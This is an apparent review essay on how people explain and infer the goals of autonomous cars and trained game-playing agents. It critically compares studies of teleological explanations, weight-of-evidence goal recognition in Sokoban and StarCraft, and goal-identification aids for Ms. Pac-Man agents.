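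Anyone could check this, because the researchers have published all the explanations and ratings as the Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions dataset (HEADD). Each explanation has at least five raters, so one could use some raters' teleology ratings to predict other raters' quality ratings. There may not have been much follow-up yet, as the publisher's page for Gyevnar and colleagues' paper listed three citations in April 2026, a year after publication.

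The raters also knew less than the writers, who had been told the car's destination. If a writer explained that the car cut across two lanes to reach its exit, the rater learned where the car was heading, which the video may not have made clear. She might have rated "its route led to that exit" just as highly, because it gives the same information without attributing a purpose to the car.

The animators decided where the blue car would stop, with safety, time or comfort in mind. A participant who writes that the car braked to avoid the child is right about the design of the scene, but the car had no driving program for her to be right or wrong about. In this respect the videos resemble Heider and Simmel's film. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that their participants explained observed behaviour and not a particular AI model, and that people who knew more about the model might prefer other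 explanations. They also chose scenes in which a viewer could plausibly work out why the car acted as it did. None of the 14 scenes showed a pointless habit of the kind a trained policy can pick up, which is the case where a purposive explanation is most likely to mislead people.

The researchers acknowledge further limits. Explanation quality was based on raters' opinions, and it is still unknown whether teleological explanations help people predict a car's behaviour. All the participants lived in the United States, and nearly all could drive. People may want other kinds of explanation for systems they understand less well, such as network traffic routing systems.

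### What the raters knew about the driver

Explanations of a "self-driving car" got about the same marks for quality and for teleology as explanations of a "car". The Bayes factor was .02 for both measures. A Bayes factor compares how probable the results are under two hypotheses, so it can provide evidence that there is no difference, whereas an ordinary significance test may fail to find a difference because there are too few data. A value of .02 means that the results were about 50 times as probable if the label had no effect as if it had one. How much weight this deserves depends partly on how large an effect the rival hypothesis allowed for. The small number of writers (54) also matters, however many explanations each contributed.

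The label varied only for the writers. In the second study, only the scene and the explanations varied, and the printed questions refer to "the self-driving car" throughout. So every rater was judging explanations of a self-driving car, even when the writer had pictured an ordinary one. The Bayes factors therefore support the claim that people who think a car drives itself write about its purposes as much as others do, and produce explanations of about the same quality. They don't show that readers accept a purpose as readily for a machine as for a human driver. Testing that would have required telling half of the raters that a person was driving.

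In *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018) varied whether raters saw a driver in the car. They showed 49 people, most of them recruited at a Swedish university, pictures of a car in eight situations, such as giving way at a crossing, each with a short description. The pictures showed a driver behind the wheel for 26 participants and nobody there for the other 23. Participants rated how intentional the behaviour was on a seven-point scale, then how plausible each of seven kinds of cause was, including a conscious goal and an uncontrollable event.

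The average rating for intentionality was 4.32 with a driver and 4.42 without. The ratings of causes differed reliably in only three of the comparisons, although a study with groups this small could easily miss moderate differences. But people agreed with each other less about the driverless car. Agreement about intentionality, where 1 is perfect, was .80 for the driverless car and .96 for the car with a driver. For the plausibility of a conscious goal, it was .83 and .94.

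Petrovych and colleagues suggest that some people may find driverless cars harder to interpret. The driverless group also probably mixed people judging a machine with people judging an ordinary car, since only 17 of its 23 members said they had noticed that nobody was driving. This mix would lower agreement only if people judge the two differently, though, and the similar averages suggest that they don't. With so few participants, it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

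The evidence on robots points in the same direction as the averages. de Graaf and Malle (2019), in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, studied how people explain robots' behaviour in words. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, write that such research suggests people spontaneously explain robots with the same tools they use for humans. They therefore propose that robots should explain their intended actions with reasons, stated as beliefs and desires, and their unintended behaviour with plain causes. A robot would then have to distinguish its intentional behaviours from the rest, which even its engineers might not be able to do for a trained policy that brakes out of habit.

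### When counterfactual explanations win

Gyevnar and colleagues doubted that the results of some earlier studies would extend to cars. In one of those studies, Celar and Byrne's (2023) *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, participants saw 16 decisions by an app that judged whether somebody was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some read counterfactual explanations, for example that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. Others read causal explanations with matching content, for example that she was under the limit because she drank little. Two further groups saw the same cases presented as decisions about whether a chemical was safe to handle, a subject they knew little about. All participants then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases.

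In the first experiment, 177 participants rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but the kind of explanation made no detectable difference to how accurately they predicted decisions. They correctly predicted 66% of the alcohol decisions and 56% of the chemical ones, where guessing would give 50%. Gyevnar and colleagues incorrectly cite this study as an example of counterfactuals improving people's predictions.

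In a second experiment, people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. This time, those who had read counterfactual explanations matched the app's decisions more often. The advantage came from cases with a good outcome, such as a driver under the limit. When the outcome was bad, causal explanations helped more. In both cases the more useful explanation mentioned the bad outcome, as in "she would have been over the limit" or "he was over the limit".

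The preference for counterfactuals in Celar and Byrne's study seems to contradict the driving result, and Gyevnar and colleagues would attribute it to the simplicity of the app. But the explanations differed as much as the systems did. Celar and Byrne wrote the explanations, tied each one to a single feature and attached it to a decision, whereas the people in the driving study had to invent changes to a whole scene. Celar and Byrne also tested no explanations that mention a goal. Until someone uses the same kinds of explanation for a simple and a complicated system, the results could be due to either the systems or the explanations.

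Celar and Byrne then reversed all the app's decisions and explanations, so that it was always wrong. People who had just seen 16 wrong decisions about alcohol still tended to predict sensible ones. Their predictions were right only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, yet they were more confident than the people predicting the chemical app, who were right 52% of the time. Celar and Byrne suggest that users may believe an AI system is trying to reach a correct decision and can do so.

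This is close to Dennett's procedure of working out what a system ought to believe and want given its purpose, and it failed because the app was not doing its job. People who can drive would probably treat a car the same way, predicting that it will do what a sensible driver would do, whatever explanation they had read. If the car does drive sensibly, they will be right, and a researcher will learn nothing about whether the explanation helped. A useful test of prediction has to include situations where the car does something a sensible driver wouldn't.

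### Whether people mean it literally

Gyevnar and colleagues accept that people may find it convenient to reason as if machines had mental states without believing that they do, as when someone says "my laptop won't talk to the printer". Ratings of perceived teleology can't distinguish this way of reasoning from actual belief, because a rater can agree that an explanation mentions the car's intentions while thinking that cars have none.

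For this point they cite, among others, Clark and Fischer's *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023). The title expresses the view that people treat a social robot as depicting an agent, much as a puppet does. Children watching a puppet show can explain that a puppet ran away because it was afraid of the crocodile, and they are right about the character even though the puppet feels nothing. The comparison works less well for cars, because a designer may give a social robot a face and a personality, but a car that stops at a crossing isn't depicting a character.

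Datteri (2025) observes that few studies of human-robot interaction set out to ask whether people believe that robots have minds. He suggests that researchers may think the question unimportant, since Dennett himself, on one reading, treated the intentional stance as only an instrument. The question does seem unimportant for prediction, because someone who literally believes that the car wants to let a woman cross expects the same behaviour from it as someone who says so figuratively.

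Beliefs about a robot's mind may still affect how people treat it. Thellman and de Graaf describe an online experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a human trying to trick a robot called Pepper. While the robot was looking away, the human moved a ball from under one cup to another. Nineteen percent of participants attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the human was deceiving it. Those participants were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a game about dividing resources. The experiment doesn't show that the attribution caused the refusals, but it suggests that people sometimes mean such attributions literally. The attribution was probably mistaken, since Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots of this kind can't represent what others believe.

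In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, the philosopher Constantine Sandis (2021) distinguishes reasons from plain causes, much as Malle does. He calls a robot's programming the structuring cause of its behaviour, and events in its surroundings the triggering causes. Read literally, "it stopped to let her cross" means that letting her cross was the car's own reason for stopping, which requires more than these two kinds of cause. People who use the sentence loosely may mean only that the car was built to stop for pedestrians and that a pedestrian was there.

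### Who gets the blame

Only the loose reading includes the people who built the car, and Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this. After an accident, it might draw attention away from the car's designers by describing what the car "wanted" or "decided", as if the car were a human driver. They add that designers could do the same unintentionally, because such wording encourages people to think of the car as a person, with consequences that are hard to foresee.

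Their experiment didn't test this, since they didn't ask participants who was responsible. One relevant result from Petrovych and colleagues is that people rated undesirable behaviour as more intentional when the car had no driver (3.71 out of 7) than when it had one (2.97). That could mean that they would hold the car responsible. It could equally mean that they thought somebody had programmed the car to behave that way, whereas a human driver might just have been careless. In that case, they would blame the designers.

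Other kinds of explanation can shift blame too. Celar and Byrne cite research in which people use counterfactuals to excuse their own poor performance, and a company could do the same by saying that its car would have stopped if the pedestrian had worn brighter clothes. A mechanistic explanation such as "the sensor failed" can shift blame by leaving out who chose the sensor.

A teleological explanation can also cite the designers' purpose instead of the machine's. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of a refused credit applicant, who may reasonably expect an explanation in terms of the bank's financial goals. For a car, the equivalent would be "the manufacturer set it to brake late so that passengers would have a smoother ride". Someone would have to check that claim against the manufacturer's records and the car's software, but nobody can check a purpose inferred from a ten-second video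 that way.

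## Explaining which goal a Sokoban or StarCraft player is pursuing

Participants in the driving study knew where the blue car was heading and explained what it did on the way. In goal recognition, the observer must infer an agent's goal from its actions. In *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024; journal version 2025), Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues studied how people justify such an inference, then built a program that justifies a machine's inferences in much the same way. The program's explanations look like people's, but it needs no information about how the player chose its moves.

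### Eighteen unfinished puzzles

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked storage places. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The study used three versions of the game. In the first, the player had to get one box to one of three places. In the second, the player had to get two boxes to two of four places. In the third, the player had to get two boxes to two of six places and could push both boxes at once.

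Each version had six scenarios, making 18 in all. In some, the player took the shortest route. In others it took a longer one, or turned aside partway as if its goal had changed. In the irrational scenarios, the player failed, for example by getting stuck in a dead end.

Thirty-six people watched a clip of each scenario that stopped before the player's plan was complete, typically about halfway through. They rated how likely each goal was from 1 to 5. Twelve of them then explained why they had rated a goal as the most likely, twelve explained why they had not rated the others that way, and twelve explained both. This produced 864 explanations, of which the researchers kept 828.

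The second set of explanations came from expert commentators on StarCraft, a strategy game in which players build up an economy and an army, act simultaneously and see only part of the map. At professional tournaments, these commentators, known as shoutcasters, explain the players' strategies to the audience during the game, and often give reasons for a player's actions without being asked. Alshehri and colleagues sampled 300 passages from an existing collection of this commentary and kept the 132 in which a commentator predicted what a player was trying to do.

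### What people cited

The researchers sorted the explanations by the concepts they contained. They report 11 concepts in the 864 Sokoban explanations, but their table for both games lists 17 labels, including relations such as cause and contrast.

People most often mentioned objects and their locations. Plans, meaning actions that the observer expected next, came third. Observational markers came fourth. Alshehri and colleagues use this term for the observed action that most influences the observer's guess about the goal. For example, one participant who had watched a series of moves cited only that the player had "positioned itself on top of the box" and concluded that it would push the box down to goal 2.

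Participants also cited evidence against a goal, such as that the player would have taken different steps if position 1 had been the goal. They did so only in the Sokoban answers, mostly in reply to the "why not" question. People who answered both questions tended to give evidence for the predicted goal in one answer and evidence against the alternatives in the other.

When the player's moves fit no goal well, participants were uncertain and talked more about what could still happen. One pointed out that if the player kept pushing the two boxes together, it could never get box 2 back onto a goal. When a plan failed or was roundabout, observers often contrasted what they thought should happen with what the player seemed to be attempting. One commentator described a player looking for a way past the enemy and not finding it.

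People could still name a goal when the player was failing to reach it, as Heider and Simmel's viewers did when the large triangle chased the disc. But the Sokoban questions encouraged them to, because participants saw a list of goals, rated each one, and then had to explain their ratings. The researchers don't report results for the irrational clips separately, so it is unclear how many participants doubted that the player was pursuing any goal.

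### Weight of evidence

The program, eXplainable Goal Recognition (XGR), explains the output of a separate goal recogniser. In these studies the recogniser was the Mirroring algorithm, which resembles inverse planning. A planner first finds the best route from the start to each goal on a list. After every observed move, it finds the best route from the current position to each goal. The algorithm joins the moves so far to each new route and compares the result with the best route from the start to the same goal. It rates a goal as more probable when the two match more closely.

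To decide which move to cite, XGR uses weight of evidence, a statistical measure of how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. For an observation $e$ and two goals $A$ and $B$, it is

$$\text{woe}(A/B : e) = \ln \frac{P(e \mid A)}{P(e \mid B)}$$

Suppose a player heading for goal A would push a box left with probability 0.8, and a player heading for goal B would do so with probability 0.2. The push is four times as likely under A, so its weight is ln 4, or about 1.39. A move equally likely under both goals has a weight of zero, and a move more likely under B has a negative weight.

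The weight measures what the push adds to the observer's earlier opinion. If both goals seemed equally likely before the push, the odds are now 4 to 1 in favour of goal A, a probability of 80%. If B had seemed three times as likely as A, the same push would raise A's probability to only 57%.

Weights from successive moves add up. Suppose the player's next push has a probability of 0.5 under A and 0.4 under B, given the first push. Its weight is ln 1.25, or about 0.22, and the two pushes together have a weight of 1.61.

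### Which move the program cites

XGR answers "why this goal?" with the highest-scoring move and "why not that one?" with the lowest-scoring move. For the second question, a planner also works out what the player would have done at that point if it had been heading for the other goal.

*Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Miller and Vered, 2023) gives the example of an agent that moves seven squares right and then one square up. There are three possible goals, and the recogniser now rates goal 2 most likely. XGR's explanation for "why goal 2?" is that the agent moved up on its eighth move. Its explanation for "why not goal 1?" is that the agent went right on its fifth move, whereas an agent heading for goal 1 would have gone up.

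However, XGR calculates a move's score from the probabilities of the two goals after all the moves so far, so the score includes the evidence from earlier moves as well as the weight of the move itself. In the example of the two pushes, the first scores 1.39 and the second 1.61, so XGR would cite the second, even though that push alone hardly distinguishes the goals.

The same thing happens on the grid. The first four moves fit all three goals equally well. The scores for goal 2 over goal 1 after that are as follows, and each move's contribution is its score minus the previous one.

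| Move | XGR's score | Added by this move |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth (right) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sixth (right) | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Seventh (right) | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Eighth (up) | 0.85 | 0.16 |

The fifth move counted most against goal 1, and the eighth counted least. The eighth move is worth citing because it was the first to separate goal 2 from goal 3, but XGR selects it because it has the highest running total against goal 1.

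Later programs partly correct this. *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) points out that evidence against a goal accumulates, so the latest move may have the lowest score simply because it came last. The new version looks for the largest drop in the score, but still chooses supporting evidence by the highest total. The program in *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer* (da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much each observation changed a goal's probability, gives older observations less weight, and often cites more than one observation.

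### Agreement with human explanations

In the first of three user studies, Alshehri and colleagues asked three graduate students to watch 15 unfinished Sokoban clips. The students saw which goals the recogniser had predicted and rejected, and marked the one or two moves that best explained each result. The researchers combined the students' choices by majority vote. XGR's explanations fully matched the students' in 11 of the 15 clips (73%) on why the player had the predicted goal, and in 14 (93%) on why it didn't have another. They also matched in 11 clips on what the player would have done if it had been pursuing another goal.

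In one clip where the students and XGR disagreed, the students explained the predicted goal by the second and seventh of the player's eight moves. The second move had taken the player away from both rival goals. XGR ranked the eighth move first, followed by the earlier moves in reverse order, from the seventh to the second.

Alshehri and colleagues suggest that the students had confused the two questions or preferred one of them. When the researchers later showed the students both explanations for the disputed clips, all three preferred XGR's. But the students may also have been choosing the most informative move, while XGR chose the move with the largest running total. The researchers didn't compare XGR with a rule that always cites the latest move, so it's hard to tell how much of the 73% agreement comes from weighing evidence.

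### Whether the explanations help

In the second study, 65 participants watched six Sokoban clips, saw the recogniser's predictions, and then said what they thought the player's goal was. They gained a point for a correct answer and lost one for a wrong answer. The 32 who also saw XGR's explanations scored higher than the 33 who didn't (p = .03). The group that saw explanations also rated the recogniser as more reliable and safer, but there was no statistically significant difference in how confident participants felt in it or how predictable they found it.

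The other group saw no explanations, so this study can't show that XGR chooses better moves to cite than another method would. Alshehri and colleagues had reported a similar result from 60 participants in 2023, but it probably isn't independent confirmation, because both papers report exactly the same average satisfaction ratings for the explanations.

In the third study, 280 people did a harder task, detecting illegal fishing. Each participant saw eight maps, each showing a vessel's track, areas closed to fishing, and areas where vessels must report their position. Some vessels' signals had disappeared, which could mean that the crew was hiding illegal activity or that coverage was poor. Participants judged which of three ports the vessel was heading for and whether the Coast Guard should intercept it.

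One group had no help. A second saw the recogniser's predictions, and a third also saw the observations XGR used to explain them. A fourth saw all of this and what the vessel would have done with a different goal.

People who saw only the predictions judged the destination less accurately than people with no help (p = .002). People who saw the full explanations were more accurate than those who saw only the predictions (p < .001), but their advantage over people with no help was uncertain (p = .1). The explanations may have done little more than undo the harm the predictions caused. The four groups did not detectably differ on whether to send the Coast Guard (p = .98). Alshehri and colleagues think the task may have demanded too much of the participants.

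People were more likely to accept a wrong prediction about the destination when they saw an explanation that cited only observations than when they saw the prediction alone. Adding what the vessel would have done instead reduced this problem and made people less likely to reject a correct prediction. People who saw the full explanations trusted the recogniser more than those who saw only its predictions, even though they made no better decisions about the Coast Guard. Both groups that saw explanations also took longer.

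In the 2025 study, Alshehri and colleagues gave people evidence for and against every goal without recommending one. They compared this format with two versions of XGR in a similar fishing task with 275 participants, in which the recogniser was wrong half the time. In three of the four scenarios designed to be hard, people judged the destination better with the new format than with XGR's explanations without probabilities. When XGR also showed each goal's probability, the new format had a statistically significant advantage in only one of them. People who used the new format were less likely to follow wrong predictions about the destination, but more likely to go against correct ones.

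da Silva Ferreira and colleagues tested explanations that openly criticise the recogniser's prediction. Their 141 participants judged which missions a team of simulated planetary rovers was carrying out. When the recogniser was wrong, the critical explanations pointed to observations that didn't fit its prediction, but participants did not significantly lower their ratings of the wrong missions. Those who saw both kinds of explanation still considered the critical ones more complete and more helpful. People's opinion of an explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps them identify the goal.

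### Evidence for a goal and the cause of a move

XGR's explanations justify inferring a goal from the observed moves, but they don't explain the moves themselves. For example, "because the agent moved up on its eighth move" gives an observer a reason to believe that the agent is heading for goal 2. An explanation of why the agent moved up would be "because it was heading for goal 2".

The second answer might be false even when the first is good. XGR would give the same explanation whether the player planned its route, repeated memorised moves, or wandered there by chance. The user studies couldn't have revealed the difference, because the researchers used a planner to generate the correct answers and did not examine how the players chose their moves.

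The explanations don't describe how the recogniser works either. Da Silva Ferreira and colleagues adopt an earlier view that explanations should cover the evidence behind a prediction, not the model. This suits a vessel analyst, who needs to know which parts of the track matter, but not an engineer who wants to know why a trained agent acted as it did.

The method also requires a fixed list of goals, and Alshehri and colleagues explicitly assume that the true goal is on it. A comparison between two listed goals can favour one even when neither fits, as with the disc that moved away from both the door and the triangle. In Sokoban, the list comes from the storage places, but a trained agent's goal may be something nobody thought to include.

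Finally, the planner needs the rules of the game, and the program is built on the assumption that the player sees the situation as the observer does. Alshehri and colleagues noticed that people sometimes separated their own view from the player's, but left this distinction out of the program for simplicity. XGR therefore stays at the first of Csibra and Gergely's two stages and can only treat a detour based on a false belief as inefficient. Once a player is stuck in a dead end, the planner cannot find a route to any goal.

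## Identifying the goal of a trained Ms. Pac-Man agent

The Sokoban studies could not show how the player had chosen its moves. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained their own Ms. Pac-Man agents. They knew which reward had shaped each agent, so they could mark people's guesses about its goal as right or wrong. They gave 100 people four aids for understanding the agents, but only a video of the agent's past play raised accuracy far above chance. With the other three, people still felt confident about roughly half of their answers.

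### Four agents in one maze

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze full of dots while ghosts hunt her. If she eats one of the few large energy pills, the ghosts turn blue for a while and she can eat them too. Towers and colleagues trained one agent on each of four rewards:

- Eat dots: +1 for every dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: +1 for every energy pill and every blue ghost.
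- Survive: +0.5 for every time step without losing a life.
- Lose a life: −0.5 for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

All four agents use the same kind of network, which estimates the Q-value of each move from the screen image. The researchers picked 20 screens, five for each goal, and generated explanations of all four agents' decisions on every screen. Participants saw an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. They answered four questions with each aid and rated their confidence in each answer. This gave 400 answers per aid, and guessing would get a quarter of them right.

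### What each aid shows

To make the video, a program searches the agent's training for a moment that resembles the current screen and plays back what the agent did next. The clip shows nothing about how the network works, so viewers have to infer the goal from movement, much as Heider and Simmel's viewers did.

Another aid forecasts the expected reward for each of the next 40 time steps, as a chart with a description in words. A Q-value is a single total, so it doesn't show when the reward will come. Someone who knows the four rewards could in principle work out the goal from the forecast, since a steady stream of small rewards suggests the goal is survival, and a less regular series of larger ones suggests it is dots.

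The remaining two aids cover only the agent's next action. One is a sentence naming the action, and the other is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced it. Programs typically make such maps by altering one part of the picture at a time and measuring how much the network's output changes.

| Aid | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
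|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar past play | 53.0% | 68% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 3.23 |

The sentence is close to a no-explanation condition. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) recommends that every study include such a condition, and suggests a plain description of the next action as one way to do it. The saliency map added nothing over this baseline.

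With 400 answers, luck could easily move a score four percentage points up or down, so participants did not do detectably better or worse than guessing with either the sentence or the map. They did beat guessing with the forecast, though mostly because of one goal. With the video, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right. Only nine did so with the forecast, and about five would by guessing.

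### Which goals people mistook for others

People who saw the video recognised the agent that ate pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the agent that ate dots only 40.5%. They mistook the dot-eater for the pill-and-ghost agent slightly more often (46 answers) than they recognised it (41). An agent eating dots will also come across energy pills, so a short clip may fit both goals. For the agent trained to lose, 45 answers were correct, 28 were pills and ghosts, and 21 were survival. An agent hunting ghosts and an agent trying to die both run at ghosts, although the ghost's colour should help to tell the two apart.

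The forecast was most accurate for the losing agent, at 50.5%, because only that agent's expected rewards are ever negative. Accuracy averaged about 30% for the other three goals.

With the next-action sentence, people correctly identified the goal of the survival agent 46.5% of the time. But they also answered "survive" for about a third of the other agents, so much of this success came from how often they gave that answer. Of their 400 answers, 144 were for survival, 111 for dots, 86 for losing a life and 59 for pills and ghosts. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than trying to lose, and they call for more research. Their suspicion would fit with the behaviour of Celar and Byrne's participants, who kept predicting sensible decisions from an app that was always wrong.

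I doubt these numbers are strong evidence that people are reluctant to think an agent is trying to lose. An even spread would give each goal 100 answers. People chose losing a life 86 times, and they chose eating pills and ghosts, a sensible goal, even less often. When the forecast showed negative rewards, people answered half the time that the agent was trying to lose, so clear evidence overcomes any reluctance they have.

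With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. People most often took the dot-eater and the survivor for the pill-and-ghost agent, the pill-and-ghost agent for the survivor, and the loser for the dot-eater. Towers and colleagues explain this as a mismatch between the features people consider important for a goal and those the network relies on. A highlighted ghost, for example, could mean that the agent is chasing it, fleeing from it or trying to be caught. That is plausible, but random guessing would also make the most popular answer wrong for all four agents about a third of the time. The clearest case is the losing agent, for which "eat dots" got 37 of 100 answers and the next most popular goal got 25.

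### Feeling that one understands

With the video, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones (only five answers were "very unconfident"). With the next-action sentence, the "very confident" answers were right 21% of the time, worse than guessing, but there were only 48 of them. With the saliency map, even confident answers were no better than guessing.

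People also rated how well each aid had helped them understand the agent's goal. The sentence scored almost as high as the video, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The forecast got the lowest rating of the four despite coming second in accuracy. I suspect people confused understanding the sentence with understanding the agent, since anyone can follow a sentence saying Ms. Pac-Man will go left. The forecast requires some idea of what a reward is, and felt difficult even when it helped.

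The preference for purposes in the driving study rested on people's ratings of explanations. Gyevnar and Towers argue that such ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation, and that researchers should also measure what people can do with it. They propose testing whether people can do things such as predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, and identify what would have to change for it to act differently.

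A test can't be used to evaluate an explanation that contains the answer. Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study had to pick the agent's goal from a list, so none of them received a teleological explanation, which would have stated the goal. The study shows how well people can identify a trained agent's goal for themselves, but it doesn't test whether being told the goal would help them predict the agent's behaviour.

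### Explanations that include a goal

An older experiment comes closer to answering that. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play a simplified StarCraft II with four actions. They drew by hand a diagram of how variables such as the number of supply depots affect each other and the reward, with each arrow tied to an action. A program then estimated the strength of these effects from the agent's training experience.

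To answer "why not build barracks?", the program follows the arrows from both the chosen and the rejected action to the reward, and reports where the two paths differ. In one example, the agent has one supply depot when three would be best. The program's answer is that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. This answer includes a mechanism and a comparison as well as a purpose.

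Four groups of 30 people watched five clips of the agent playing. One group got no explanations. Another read only which relevant variable an action was likely to increase. The other two got the causal explanations, one in an abstract version and the other in a more detailed one. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each, earning two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know". A person who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

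People without explanations averaged 8.53 on the prediction task, and those who read about relevant variables averaged 8.97. People who read the abstract causal explanations averaged 10.90, significantly more than either group (p = .006 and p = .034). Those who read the detailed version averaged 10.20, which was not significantly better than the first two groups. Although the abstract causal explanations improved predictions, people who read them did not report significantly better understanding of the agent or more trust in it. The next-action sentence in Ms. Pac-Man had the reverse effect, making people feel they understood the agent better without improving their predictions.

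The improvement can't be attributed to the goal alone, because the causal explanations also gave a chain of effects and a comparison with the rejected action. The researchers took the stated goal from their own diagram and didn't look for it in the network. Their fitted equations predicted the StarCraft agent's actions about 95% of the time, but only about 57% for a simulated walking robot. Even the 95% figure shows only that the diagram matches what the agent does.

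Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object that the method breaks down in games with many units. Whenever units are destroying the enemy's base, there will be an arrow from them to the base, and a viewer could see that without help. Their own program learns a diagram from recorded play, using features chosen by experts. They tested it on eight experienced strategy gamers, who had to predict what would happen a few steps later in a small strategy game. The players were right in 8 of 8 cases with the diagram and 4 of 8 without it.

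Zhang and colleagues call this exploratory, and the comparison is confounded because only the people without the diagram could look back at earlier moments of the game. They also say that their diagrams are meant to match the agent's behaviour and do not recover the network's computation. Another study, *ReShap* (2026), has people predict an Atari agent's action from selected game states and a simplified version of its policy. It uses gameplay clips only to ask people how much they trust the agent.

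There is also some evidence that people predict an agent's behaviour better if they work out its goals themselves. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) had 39 people watch two simulated robots in small grid worlds and then predict their routes through new layouts. Coloured shapes stood for things such as mud and recharge stations, so people couldn't base their predictions on how a sensible robot would treat mud.

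Narayan asked 25 of the participants to explain their predictions. Fifteen mostly reasoned about what the robot gained or lost from each feature, and they predicted better than most of the others, who used approaches such as copying earlier demonstrations or restating the task. But only one to four people used each of the other styles, and people who reason well may be better at both predicting and explaining. The robots also followed the best possible policy for a known reward, so inferring the reward was bound to help participants predict their behaviour, whereas a trained network is not guaranteed to follow such a policy.

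### Reward bars and saliency maps

Most of these aids give people little information about what produced an action, but reward bars are an exception. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared them with saliency maps in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They built a game in which an agent repeatedly has to attack one of four areas of a map. Six networks each estimate one kind of future reward, such as damage to a friendly fort, and the agent picks the action with the highest total. The bars show all six estimates for each action, so people see the numbers that determine the agent's choice.

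The 124 participants had never taken an AI course. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which area the agent would attack, then saw what it did. Some also saw reward bars, saliency maps or both. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both aids described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = .005). On their own, the bars had a clear effect (p = .012) and the maps a marginal one (p = .086). Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed an especially odd pattern in which the agent predicted large penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies. During training it had sometimes hit friendly units through random moves, and its estimates still reflected this. A film of the trained agent would hardly have revealed the pattern, because the agent attacked friendly units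 only when it had no other option.

But the aids did not reliably improve predictions. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation. At one decision, 77% of participants predicted wrongly, typically expecting the agent to attack a weak enemy tank that threatened a friend. At three other decisions, participants with both aids did worst and those with neither did best. Some participants with both aids tried to take everything into account, and that group ran out of time more often than the other three combined.

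In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested reward bars after users in an earlier study had found saliency maps hard to interpret. Participants had to work out the priorities of agents that drove on a simulated highway or played Pac-Man. The bars helped in both cases, and generally helped more than a summary of the moments when the agent's choice mattered most.

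That seems at odds with the poor results for the reward forecast in Ms. Pac-Man. The results probably differ because Septon and colleagues labelled each bar with a kind of reward, such as "eating normal pill", which nearly reveals the goal, while the forecast showed only the amounts and times of rewards.

Saliency maps did better in an easier task. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people could match the maps to the Pac-Man clips they came from, but this doesn't require any idea of the agent's goal.

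Counterfactual images are a more recent alternative. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) makes the smallest change it can to a Pac-Man screen that leads the agent to choose a different move. If Pac-Man takes a detour but goes straight to a pill when the ghost is removed, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour. In the paper's user study, this method did best at helping people analyse the strategies of agents trained on different rewards. Towers and colleagues nevertheless interpret both this study and the one by Septon and colleagues as further cases in which people performed poorly but felt confident.

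### What counts as the right answer

Towers and colleagues mark an answer as correct if it names the reward used in training. One of Septon and colleagues' Pac-Man agents concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many, even though each pill earned it the smallest reward. Septon and colleagues were therefore more careful, and watched several full games and checked the agents' Q-values before deciding what each agent preferred.

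The Ms. Pac-Man agents may have needed the same check, since Towers and colleagues noticed that the agents sometimes made poor moves for their supposed goals. If an agent trained to survive keeps running into ghosts, a viewer who answers "lose a life" describes its behaviour well but gets no point. Trained agents can also end up pursuing something other than their reward. The marking can't detect this, and neither can the forecast, which predicts the training reward whatever the agent is pursuing.

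It is also unclear how high a score was possible. Two goals often lead to the same move, so it may be impossible to work out the goal from a single moment. An inverse-planning program's score on the same clips would give a ceiling for comparison. People's 53% would be excellent if the program scored 60%, but would mean they missed a lot if it scored 95%. Showing whole games, or more than one moment from the same agent, would probably make the goals easier to tell apart.

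The list of goals was also fixed, as in the Sokoban studies, so participants couldn't answer that an agent had two goals, a useless habit or none of these. The task in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) is more open and closer to the problem an engineer faces. People search videos of a simulated car for the event that makes it switch from one way of driving to another, such as from normal driving to trying to hit other cars.

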